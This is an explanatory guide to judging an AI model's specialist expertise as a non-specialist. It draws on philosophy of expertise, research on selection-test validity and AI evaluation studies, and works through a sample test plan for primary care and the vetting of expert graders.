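# How to assess a model's specialist expertise when you are not a specialist

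## Why a non-specialist struggles to judge a specialist

Assessing expertise means finding out how well a person or an AI model does the work of a specialised field such as medicine, chemistry or management consulting. The assessor is often a non-specialist, someone who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether work in the field is right. Patients, jurors and hiring managers have long been in that position. Many of the people who build or read evaluations of AI models are in it too, because the models answer questions about drug doses and reaction conditions that these people could not answer themselves. Philosophers were working on the general problem long before AI models existed.

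In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can examine another and find out whether he really knows what he claims to know. For example, can someone without medical knowledge tell a doctor from a pretender? Most philosophers now discuss the question in the form Goldman (2001) gave it in *Experts*.

### Two experts and a novice

Goldman imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other, and calls this the novice/2-expert problem. Suppose two chemists disagree about whether a reaction is safe to run in a larger vessel. Another chemist could compare their claims with what she already believes about the subject. The novice has no such beliefs, or none he would rely on, so he cannot do this. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but this does not help the novice, because it would allow him to believe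 both chemists at once.

The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, and compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only an expert can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. "This spectrum rules out the second compound" is esoteric, and most novices would not understand it. "That mole should come off within a month" is also esoteric, because the patient can understand it but can't tell whether it is true. A statement can also go from esoteric to exoteric over time. Goldman's example is an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be one, but on the day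 anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. How useful this evidence is varies a good deal by profession.

Most of the premises in an expert's argument take specialist knowledge to assess, so a novice can rarely check the argument itself. Goldman suggests watching two experts debate instead. If one answers every point and her opponent never answers hers, she probably knows more. He adds, more hesitantly, that quick and smooth replies may be a sign of mastery, but warns that coached witnesses reply smoothly too.

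Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that skill in debate deserves much weight. He cites a German television debate from January 2019, in which a lung physician and an epidemiologist argued about whether nitrogen oxides do harm at concentrations near the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The physician was quick-witted and made the common-sense argument that smokers inhale far more of the gas and do not die within months. The epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. The physician came across as slightly more convincing, although he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and the great majority of scientists in the field sided with his opponent. This is a single case, but novices most need help in cases like it. Skill in debate is even weaker evidence of a consultant's expertise, since a persuasive presentation is part of what the client pays for. A language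 model produces fluent rebuttals at the same speed whether it is right or wrong, so an evaluator cannot use speed or fluency to judge its expertise.

Credentials are more useful for judging a physician. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because they show that other doctors believe this one has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the judgment of the people who grant it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which questioned the real expertise of a heavily credentialed field. A chemist's doctorate is good evidence of expertise in her own branch of chemistry but weaker evidence of expertise in a neighbouring one. Management consultants generally need no licence, so a client has to judge them by the firm's name. Grundmann adds that a title reflects past competence. Peter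 Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he began to dispute that a virus causes AIDS.

A specialist's conflicts of interest are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A patient has reason to discount a physician's praise of a drug if the physician takes fees from its maker. The same is true of a client whose consultant recommends a further project that his own firm would carry out, or a town where the factory's own chemist says its waste is harmless. A conflict of interest is a reason to trust someone less, but plenty of people without one are incompetent. A bias that a whole field shares is nearly invisible from outside.

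Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only a specialist can judge at first can later become ones a novice can check. For example, a chemist predicts that a powder will dissolve and the solution will turn blue, and the novice watches it happen. If a specialist is repeatedly right on questions with many possible answers, luck is not a plausible explanation. Grundmann agrees about chemistry, experimental physics and astrophysics, but finds no such record in history, politics or mathematics, and notes that many confirmations happen in laboratories, where a visitor would not understand them.

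A patient can only partly judge a physician's record. He can see that he got better, but he might have got better anyway, so he needs to know how untreated patients fared. A consultant's record is the hardest to judge, because profits may rise two years after a reorganisation for many unrelated reasons. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives an example of how even a clean record may not show whether the work was needed. If the new brake pads work, the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but most drivers have no way to find out whether the old ones needed replacing. Patients and clients face the same problem with an operation that the surgeon carried out well or a reorganisation that finished on time.

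Even a complete and correctly scored record can mislead if it is short. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of agents who try to estimate how often a coin lands heads. In every round, each agent tosses the coin once and can see how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version the agents learn only from their own tosses, and in another they also shift their estimates towards those of the agents with the best records. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, the agents who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate than those who learned only from their own tosses, and standing in the group became a much poorer guide to who was right. Good records in the early rounds were mostly luck, but everyone moved towards the agents who had them, and the estimates became too alike for the records to separate them. When Huang made the agents wait 50 rounds before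 listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. The simulation is far simpler than a real profession, but its warning about early success applies to anyone who picks an adviser because of a few correct predictions.

### Agreement among experts who are not independent

If nine chemists back one answer and one backs another, siding with the nine looks obvious. Goldman uses a short piece of probability theory to show when it is a mistake. Take some hypothesis, H. The weight of one chemist's endorsement is a ratio: the probability that she endorses H if it is true, divided by the probability that she endorses it if it is false. Say, for illustration, that the figures are 80% and 20%. The ratio is then 4, and a novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident in H. If a colleague, Y, endorses H as well, the novice multiplies by a further factor:

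P(Y endorses H, given that she does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that she does and H is false)

If Y worked separately and is equally good, the factor is again 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and the novice can be about 94% confident. If Y endorses whatever she endorses, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the novice stays at 80%. A colleague who follows her only 40% of the time, whether or not she is right, adds nothing either. Y's agreement raises the novice's confidence only if Y is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have run his own experiment, or he may have listened to her reasons, tried to defeat them and failed.

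A second physician who examines the patient adds more evidence than one who only reads a colleague's notes and agrees. Agreement between two laboratories that ran the same measurement separately also adds a lot, but agreement among three consultants who applied their firm's standard template may add very little.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples that make the principle look plausible, such as a guru with slavish followers, are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Jennifer Lackey pressed a similar point, which Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer quickly, or made sure that Beth was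 good at logic, his copying is some evidence that the answer is right. This is correct, but it fits Goldman's formula well enough, because a copier who checks is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. The remaining question in such cases is the factual one of how carefully people copy.

Barnett also shows that agreement can add no evidence even when everyone judges carefully. In one example, a woman tells the sex of chickens from their head movements and is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by the chicken's strut, also with 90% accuracy. She judges a certain chicken female and the millions judge it male. If nobody misapplies either method, an onlooker should give even odds that the chicken is female, because once one person had applied the strut method, all the others were certain to agree. Barnett's rule is that agreement adds nothing to a single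 opinion if an onlooker could have predicted it with certainty. Similarly, if five physicians all grade a model's answer by looking up the same guideline, their agreement adds little to one physician's grade.

### Whether using these criteria already takes expertise

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them, but argues that a novice cannot apply them well enough to settle a serious dispute. Every scientist relies on other scientists, and a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, so judging whether experts are independent requires knowing the field well enough to tell sensible deference from uncritical agreement. Incentives are also hard to judge. Sceptics about climate change may take money from industry, but they answer that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice lacks the knowledge to explain why one source of money corrupts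 more than the other. Credentials don't settle the dispute either, because people on both sides have them. Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend trust they already have to new sources, but don't give a foundation to someone who has no idea whom to trust or who already trusts the wrong people.

The German television debate is a fair test of this. Grundmann says that a few minutes on Wikipedia would have been enough to judge between the two speakers, because the physician ran a hospital while the epidemiologist did research on the question at issue. Anyone can read that, but drawing the right conclusion takes a little expertise. The viewer has to accept that the question belongs more to epidemiology than to lung medicine, even though 113 people, mostly doctors, had co-signed the physician's statement. Grundmann also admits that agreement among experts is a circular criterion unless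 the novice has some other way to identify the experts. His own way is to trust science as an institution that selects competent people, at least until there are signs that it has stopped doing so. That is very nearly Levy's conclusion, and Levy's argument is the stronger one in cases like this.

A non-specialist can judge an eclipse prediction without knowing astronomy, because anyone can see whether the sun has gone dark. Levy grants that some track records are this plain, but answers that disputes involving them don't last, since everybody has already looked. That is fair for public controversies, but a person who commissions an assessment can ask for predictions before the outcome is known. She can also have two physicians work separately, where a television viewer could only guess whether they had influenced each other. Levy's objection is strong when an outsider has to detect whether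 specialists are independent, but much weaker when the assessor can arrange for them to be.

One of his own examples shows both the use and the limits of exoteric evidence with AI. He writes that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions, but can easily see when ChatGPT breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. He would not see a failure such as a wrong drug dose in a well-formed sentence.

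### When professional judgment deserves trust at all

The discussion so far assumes that the field has real experts, but some fields have none. Grundmann notes that Franz Gall, who read personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because skull shape does not reveal personality. The philosopher Mizrahi goes much further, arguing that expert opinion in general is weak evidence because studies of expert performance do not find experts significantly more likely to be right than novices.

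The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite positions, Kahneman having studied errors of judgment and Klein the intuitions of people such as firefighters. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives a more useful answer. It concludes that the quality of a professional's intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. An environment can be predictable even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but better moves reliably improve the odds. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback has to be immediate and accurate. They cite James Shanteau's 1992 work, among others, to argue that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. If this is right, Mizrahi's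 claim is too broad, because fields differ too much in what they allow people to learn for a single verdict to hold for all of them.

Chemistry meets both conditions more often than most professions. The same reagents under the same conditions tend to give the same product, and a chemist who expected something else may find out the same afternoon. Strategy consulting meets them poorly. *Expertise*, a chapter of online notes on corporate decision-making, uses mergers as an example and asks how many chances a manager is likely to get in a whole career to learn from clear feedback. It also notes that recruiters typically never find out how well the people they chose do the job. In medicine, the feedback varies by task. A radiologist who learns what the surgeon found gets it promptly, but a doctor whose patients do not come back may repeat a mistake for years. A physician's confidence may therefore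 deserve trust on one question and not on the next.

How far someone assessing a model can rely on an expert's verdict depends on the field. A chemist who says that a synthesis will fail has probably learned to predict that kind of outcome. If a senior consultant says that a model's market-entry plan is poor, her opinion may be the best available and still be a weak guide to whether the plan would work.

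### Validity, reliability and the two tasks

Psychologists who design tests judge a measurement by its construct validity, predictive validity and reliability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A chemistry quiz that rewards remembering textbook sentences has little construct validity as a test of planning a synthesis. Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later job performance, such as the correlation between applicants' scores on a consulting firm's entry test and managers' ratings of them two years later. Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement, or a second grader, gives the same result, for example when two physicians grade the same answer separately and both give it seven out of ten.

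Grades can be highly reliable and still have no validity. Two graders who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree perfectly, as with Barnett's chicken-sexers. Non-specialists are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can count how often graders agree but cannot see what the graders are agreeing about.

A non-specialist who wants to assess a model has to choose human experts and then use them to assess it. The evidence that helps in choosing the experts does not carry over to assessing the model. Goldman's criteria, for example, are about people. A physician who passed her licensing exam also spent years on wards, and the exam can serve as a credential partly because people who pass it have usually had that training. A model that passes the same exam has not, so its score supports fewer conclusions about what else it can do.

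Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no mathematics but has a brilliant friend who instantly gives him the answer to anything he is asked. Max's answers are as good as an expert's, so a list of correct answers would not distinguish him from an expert. But he is not one, because he cannot reason from the evidence himself. Goldman's definition of expertise accordingly includes the ability to apply what one knows to new questions. This is one reason to give a model unfamiliar problems or a work-sample test, in which it does a representative piece of the actual job.

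Mistakes in choosing the experts also lead to mistakes in the assessment. If the physicians who write a test's answer key get an answer wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a non-specialist can't tell from the score that this has happened.

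## Deciding what to test and in what form

Evaluators need to decide what the job consists of before they write questions for a model. Personnel psychologists call this step job analysis. They list the tasks of a role, estimate how often each one comes up and how much harm a mistake would do, and use the list to choose what to test. The resulting test plan gives the number of cases for each task, the material the candidate receives and the work it has to hand back. Evaluators who skip this step tend to test whatever already has questions and an answer key, which in medicine usually means licensing exams.

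### A small test plan for a primary care physician

For example, a non-specialist testing a model on a primary care physician's work can use appointment and prescription records to work out how often each task comes up. Judging how much harm an error could do takes medical knowledge, so she would ask at least two physicians to score that harm independently, from 1 for a nuisance to 10 for death or lasting harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

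| Task | Share of the work | Cost of an error | Share × cost | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaints, such as coughs and back pain | 36% | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| Follow-up of long-term conditions, such as diabetes | 30% | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Checking and renewing prescriptions | 20% | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Interpreting routine test results | 12% | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| Spotting an emergency behind an ordinary complaint | 2% | 10 | 20 | 10 |

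The products add up to 200, so in a test of 100 cases each task gets half its product. Minor complaints are the most common task but get fewer cases than prescriptions. Hidden emergencies get ten cases instead of the two that frequency alone would give them.

Ten cases are still too few to show that a model is safe. If a model misses a proportion *p* of such emergencies, its chance of catching *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that misses 26% of them has about a 5% chance of catching all ten. With thirty cases, a model that misses just under 10% has the same chance of catching them all. An evaluator worried about missed emergencies should write another twenty cases and report the result separately, because adding them to the total would give emergencies too much weight.

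The severity scores need checking too. If the physicians thought a missed emergency was 30 times as bad as a nuisance, rather than 10 times, the task should get a quarter of the cases. If two models swap ranks under a different but equally reasonable set of weights, the total score doesn't show which is better.

Each row then needs a description of its cases. Of the 30 prescription cases, perhaps 12 should be renewals that a doctor ought to approve, 12 should contain a problem such as an interaction between two drugs, and 6 should lack information that the decision depends on. Without the safe renewals, a model could get full marks by objecting to everything.

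### What clinicians would ask a model to do

A test plan based on a physician's working day may still cover the wrong tasks, since people will hand over only some of their work to a model. *57 Healthcare Professionals Told Us What They Need from AI* (Hassaan and Kavanagh, 2026) reports a survey by Scale, which builds evaluations and training tasks for AI developers. Scale asked 47 physicians, pharmacists and other clinicians to write three prompts each for an assistant with full access to their systems, and sorted the 141 prompts by the abilities they required.

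Most prompts called for several kinds of work. In 77% the clinician wanted a finished document, such as a letter or a handover note, and in 72% the model would have to gather and reconcile information from different sources. It would have to use clinical judgment in 43%, put events in chronological order in 38%, spot anomalies or missing data in 31%, and apply a guideline or local rule in 25%. In 89% of the prompts that needed judgment, the model also had to collect information or produce a document.

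A typical licensing exam question describes a patient in one paragraph, includes the facts that matter and offers a few possible answers. By contrast, one emergency physician in the survey described a 48-year-old woman on her third visit in a month with a rash and body aches. The physician wanted the model to go through the results of the two earlier visits, list the diagnoses that might have been missed, and recommend further tests. An exam could ask about the same disease, but the question's writer would already have picked out the relevant facts.

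The percentages should not go straight into a test plan. People asked to imagine an assistant with full access to the records will probably ask it to search them, so the wording of the request may explain part of the 72%. The respondents were also a convenience sample, and what they wrote down may differ from what they would ask if they had such a tool.

Specialists' descriptions of individual tasks are more useful, because they contain details that an outsider would leave out. For example, a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) in the normal range can still be a sign of danger for a patient whose usual level is much lower. An oncology pharmacist explained that checking a chemotherapy prescription, which looks like clicking "approve", requires her to consider organ function, earlier treatment cycles and accumulated toxicity. An emergency physician pointed out that a model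 can correctly call chest pain muscular and still fail at the job if it has not ruled out a tear in the aorta.

Given these details, the test-result cases should include the patient's earlier results, and the emergency cases should give points for ruling out the dangerous diagnosis as well as for naming the likely one. Some cases should have a missing or contradictory record, since the same physician estimated that electronic retrieval works only 75–80% of the time.

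### From knowing to doing

In 1990 the medical educator George Miller arranged the ways of assessing a doctor in a four-level pyramid. The bottom level tests whether she knows the facts, the second whether she knows how to apply them, the third whether she can show how under observation, and the top whether she does it in daily practice.

A knowledge exam covers the two lower levels, knowing a fact and knowing how to use it. A question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller tests the first, and a written case about a patient with liver disease who wants that painkiller tests the second. Exams are cheap to run, and a few hundred questions can cover a large part of a field.

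In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Some questions are about situations the candidate has faced, and others are about imagined ones. A physician's account of a past case is some evidence of what she does in practice. A model has no past patients to describe, so it can only be asked about imagined situations, which are effectively written cases. A model may explain that a doctor should check kidney function before prescribing a drug, and then leave out the check when it writes the prescription.

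A work-sample test would catch that omission, because the model has to write the prescription. This kind of test belongs at the "shows how" level. The model gets the patient's file and produces the document a physician would. OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of tasks based on professionals' work, takes this form.

Some medical work happens in conversation, which a file can't reproduce. Medical schools test this work with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, a circuit of stations with actors as patients. At each station the candidate has a few minutes to take a history, explain a diagnosis or deal with an upset relative, while an examiner fills in a marking sheet. There are many stations because a doctor may handle one case well and the next badly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the British licensing assessment combines this kind of test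 with a multiple-choice paper. It also gives the example of AMIE, a Google system that takes medical histories and suggests diagnoses. Patient actors and specialists rated AMIE's conversations on rubrics based partly on the British assessment.

In a simulated case, the candidate has to ask for information. An actor playing a patient with back pain can withhold that his groin has gone numb, a sign of an emergency, until the candidate asks about it. A written case would have to either include that fact or omit it. A text-only model can't examine anyone, so the actor or a script has to supply physical examination findings when the model requests them.

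Only a trial period, in which the candidate does the real job under supervision for some weeks, reaches the top of the pyramid. A model might draft replies to patients, with a physician checking each one before sending it. Trial periods come late in an assessment because they are slow and a mistake may reach a patient.

Tests at the higher levels are closer to the job but cover less of it. A physician might answer 200 exam questions in the time that a dozen OSCE stations take, and a trial period includes only the illnesses patients happen to bring. An exam is therefore a sensible way to rule out weak candidates before paying actors to play patients. But a model that will be able to look things up at work may fail an exam from memory and still do the job well, so it should have the same reference sources in the test.

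### What research on hiring has found

Personnel psychologists compare forms of test by their predictive validity, which runs from 0, where scores don't predict job performance at all, to 1, where they predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research and estimated the validity of 19 selection procedures. Its estimate for work samples was 0.54, the same as in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984).

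Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the relationships were considerably weaker than the field had believed. The table sets their estimates beside the older ones. Validity also varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the level they would expect a test to exceed in about nine out of ten.

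| Form of test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 9 of 10 workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centre (a series of simulated exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
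| Trial period | 0.44 | none | none |

Structured interviews now predict job performance best on average, but their results vary so much that, at the low end of each method's range, work samples and knowledge tests do slightly better. Sackett and colleagues had too little information to make a new estimate for trial periods. These studies don't cover the OSCE, and the most similar method they include is the assessment centre.

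Most of the estimates fell because researchers disputed how to correct the raw correlations. A raw correlation understates a test's value, partly because supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable. For structured interviews, the data behind the 1998 estimate had a raw correlation of 0.28, and correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.37.

The remaining rise to 0.51 came from a correction for range restriction. Suppose a consulting firm hires only people with top marks on its entry test. Its staff's marks will then hardly differ, so they will correlate only weakly with performance, even if the test separated strong applicants from weak ones very well. Researchers correct for this by comparing how widely scores vary among applicants and among the people hired. In the interview research, they had this comparison for only 14 of 245 studies and applied the average correction to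 all 245.

Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they say that about 80% of the studies in this literature are concurrent, meaning that researchers gave the test to current employees, whom the employer had hired by some other method. Unless that method was very similar to the new test, the employees' scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores would. They calculate that the spread usually shrinks by less than 10%, so a large correction makes the test look better than it is.

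The fall for work samples, from 0.54 to 0.33, has a different cause and comes mainly from better data. The 1998 figure relied on a narrative review from 1974. Sackett and colleagues replaced that review with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies and 10,469 people, which found a raw correlation of 0.26. Allowing for unreliable performance measures raised this to 0.33. Neither team corrected for range restriction, because 53 of the 54 studies were concurrent.

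Other psychologists have objected strongly to the new approach. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, call the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected sweeping, and point out that missing information about range restriction does not mean that there was none. They cite meta-analyses from 1980 and 1984 that found similar validities in concurrent studies and in studies of applicants. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national data and adjust it downward. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that many concurrent studies do show range restriction when researchers measure it. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only when the old and new selection methods correlate above about 0.7 and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think it implausible that the average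 study met both conditions.

The dispute matters most for cognitive ability tests, since Oh and colleagues cite evidence that range restriction is stronger for these tests than for personality measures. If they are right, general ability may predict performance nearly as well as, or better than, tests built for a particular job. The dispute matters less for work samples, because Sackett and colleagues' estimate for them rises only to 0.36 even with the largest correction they consider plausible.

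For an assessor of AI models, this research supports starting with a job analysis, which Sackett and colleagues recommend, because tests that sample the job itself do at least reasonably well. Range restriction also has a counterpart among models. If every leading model scores above 95% on an exam, their scores differ too little to help anyone choose between them.

Employers should not choose a test by its ranking alone. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* agrees with a critic that comparing tests should not be a "horse race", because cost, time and the kind of performance an employer wants to predict matter too. Employers can also combine tests. In the 1998 figures, a cognitive ability test and a work sample together reached 0.63, more than either alone.

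### What a validity of 0.33 means in practice

Suppose a consulting firm has 100 applicants for 20 jobs, and half the applicants would do the job well. If the firm picked 20 at random, it would expect 10 good consultants. The table shows how many it could expect if it tested everyone and hired the 20 highest scorers, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Validity of the test | Good consultants among the 20 hired |
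|---|---|
| 0 (picking at random) | 10 |
| 0.33 (work sample, 2022 estimate) | about 14 |
| 0.42 (structured interview, 2022 estimate) | about 15 |
| 0.54 (work sample, 1998 estimate) | about 16 |
| 1 (a perfect test) | 20 |

Under the new estimate for work samples, the firm can expect about two fewer good consultants out of twenty than under the old one. The test is still well worth using, but six of the twenty people the firm picks with it will disappoint.

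The test is much weaker for a single comparison, and someone who chooses between two candidates on one test score should expect to be wrong often. If two randomly chosen applicants take a test with a validity of 0.33, the one with the higher score will be the better consultant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With a validity of 0.54, the figure is 68%.

*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions* objects that corrected validities are unusable in practice, because employers have to accept measurement error. The objection is fair for the example. If the firm counts people as good when supervisors rate them in the top half, the raw correlation of 0.26 is the better guide, and the expected number falls to about 13.

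### Why an exam may predict a doctor's skill but not a model's

All these correlations come from data on people. Applying them to AI models requires an argument, and that argument is weak for knowledge exams.

Sun and colleagues imagine a medical practice that wants to hire a junior doctor, "Dr. A.I.", who has excellent results on the United States medical licensing exam. With a human applicant, the practice could assume years of experience on wards, where doctors learn to chase a missing blood result, notice that a patient is frightened and call a senior colleague when two records conflict. The exam tests none of these skills, but people who do well on it usually have them because medical training also develops them.

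A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *K* be a physician's exam knowledge and *U* her ability at the things the exam leaves out. Measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with 0 for the average physician. Suppose, for illustration, that

performance = 0.2*K* + 0.4*U* + other influences

If *K* and *U* correlate at 0.5 among physicians, the validity of the exam is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. This matches the 2022 estimate for job knowledge tests, and in this example half of it comes from abilities the exam does not test. A model might be two standard deviations above the average physician on *K* and two below on *U*. Someone relying on the exam would expect its performance to be 0.8 standard deviations above average, but the equation gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is worse than the average physician. A pass mark set for human candidates has the same weakness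 when an evaluator applies it to a model.

Nobody knows the true figures for models, but their abilities may also be correlated. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis in which three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' results on 27 tasks. They take this as a reason to measure underlying abilities, which might predict how a model will do on new tasks, but warn that categories developed for people may not fit AI. The finding is some evidence that a model that does well on one test will do well on another. It is much weaker evidence that the model will chase a missing result or know when to call a colleague, because the 27 tasks were benchmark tests.

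More direct evidence would come from giving the same models both exams and tests closer to the job. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) did something like this with 30 medical benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, ranked first on tasks with checkable answers, many of them multiple-choice questions, but eighth of the twelve models listed for open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the checkable tasks and first on the open-ended ones.

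The form of the test clearly affected the ranking, but the reason is uncertain. Automated judges graded the open-ended answers, and for most of those benchmarks one judge was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which may score answers from other OpenAI models too highly. The open-ended benchmarks also tested different content from the exams. The results are a good reason not to choose a model for open-ended work by its exam rank, but they don't show which model would be the better assistant in a clinic.

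An exam total can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. Sun and colleagues cite research on the Japanese medical licensing exams, in which GPT-4 passed but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. Such an answer may lose no more marks than any other wrong answer, although in practice it could be a severe error. Counting severe errors separately would show the difference.

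Physicians in the Scale survey had also noticed the gap between exams and practice. One complained that AI companies think a model that passes board questions "can also write correct plans", even though a correct plan depends on the hospital and the patient.

A better use of an exam is to identify the abilities that are taken for granted in human candidates and then test the model for them directly. In the plan for the primary care physician, the prescription and test-result cases should be work samples with full records, some of them incomplete. Minor complaints and hidden emergencies suit simulated conversations, because the model has to find out which it is dealing with. Follow-up of long-term conditions needs both formats. A short knowledge exam can come first to rule out models that lack the basic facts.

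| Question about the model | Suitable form | Level of Miller's pyramid | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have the facts of the field? | Knowledge exam | Knows | Whether it uses them when nobody prompts it |
| Does it make a sensible decision when all the facts are in front of it? | Written cases, or structured-interview questions about imagined situations | Knows how | Whether it can find the facts, and whether it follows its own advice |
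| Can it produce a letter, plan or report that a professional could use? | Work sample | Shows how | How it copes when the task changes halfway through |
| Does it ask for what it needs and respond to the answers? | Simulated case | Shows how | How it deals with real patients, who don't follow a script |
| Does the work go better when people use it? | Trial period | Does | How often it makes rare but severe errors, unless the trial is very large |

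## Finding and vetting the experts who write and grade

Experts write the cases in a test plan, settle the right answers and grade the model's output. A non-specialist who hires them cannot judge their medicine or chemistry, but she can check their records and have others in the field judge their work. She first defines the specialty narrowly. Then she verifies each candidate's licence and experience, holds a structured interview and sets a paid trial task, which two established experts grade without knowing who did it. After hiring, she keeps checking the experts with gold items, which are tasks whose grades are already settled.

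The weak point is choosing the two established experts, because she has nobody to grade them. Levy argues that outsiders can only extend trust they already have, so she has to start from an institution she trusts. For primary care, she could approach physicians who examine other doctors for a national licensing body, or who run training programmes. The two should work in different places and neither should nominate the other, since former colleagues may make the same mistakes.

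### Which physicians to look for

A job advertisement for a "physician" is too broad. An advertisement for the primary care plan might ask for a family doctor who has treated adult outpatients in a particular country within the past year.

Subspecialists know more about their own area, but they may hold a generalist's work to the wrong standard. A cardiologist might mark a model down for not ordering a heart scan that a family doctor would reasonably postpone. Generalists should therefore write and grade most of a test of general practice. A subspecialist can settle specific questions, such as how to treat a rare condition, and an emergency physician could review the ten cases with a hidden emergency.

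Guidelines, drug names, laboratory units and available referral services differ between countries. If the model will be used in one country, the experts should practise there. If it will be used in several, the evaluator can write a separate answer key for each or keep only the cases on which physicians from all of them agree. The second option is cheaper, but it removes the cases in which local practice matters. If a mixed panel grades from a single key, two graders may disagree simply because they trained in different countries.

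### Records and interviews

Many medical regulators publish a register of licensed doctors. The evaluator should look up the candidate's name and number herself, read any restrictions on the licence, and check the candidate's face against photo identification on a video call, because an impostor can use a real doctor's number. She should also confirm the candidate's job through the hospital's main telephone line instead of a number the candidate supplies.

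*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI vetted the professionals who wrote its work-sample tasks. Contributors needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a strong résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They averaged 14 years' experience. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and had at least five professionals in each of 44 occupations.

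OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks themselves, then chose people who consistently wrote good ones and trained them as reviewers. The best reviewers went on to find and train more. A team can grow quickly this way, but the researchers can hardly have been experts in all 44 occupations. They could judge a nursing task's clarity much better than its clinical accuracy, and their early choices influenced who joined later. As a partial safeguard, someone from the relevant occupation reviewed every task.

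A firm's acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well it selects experts, because the rate depends on how many unsuitable people apply. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, claims to accept only 1–2% of its applicants. According to the same article, applicants to platforms of this kind are interviewed on video by an AI avatar that analyses their answers as well as their "ums", pacing and words per minute. A firm could accept only 2% of applicants by choosing the most fluent speakers rather than the people with the most expertise.

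Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from experts' judgments, considers knowledge of the field necessary but not sufficient (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*). It also wants people who can assess reasoning under uncertainty, separate evidence from interpretation, and notice when a plausible answer relies on a hidden assumption. It favours those whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge. Before joining a panel, every candidate works through some cases that already have scores and others that are ambiguous. The exercises test how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, and don't require candidates to reach the company's own answer. Each panel must include people from different professional and intellectual backgrounds.

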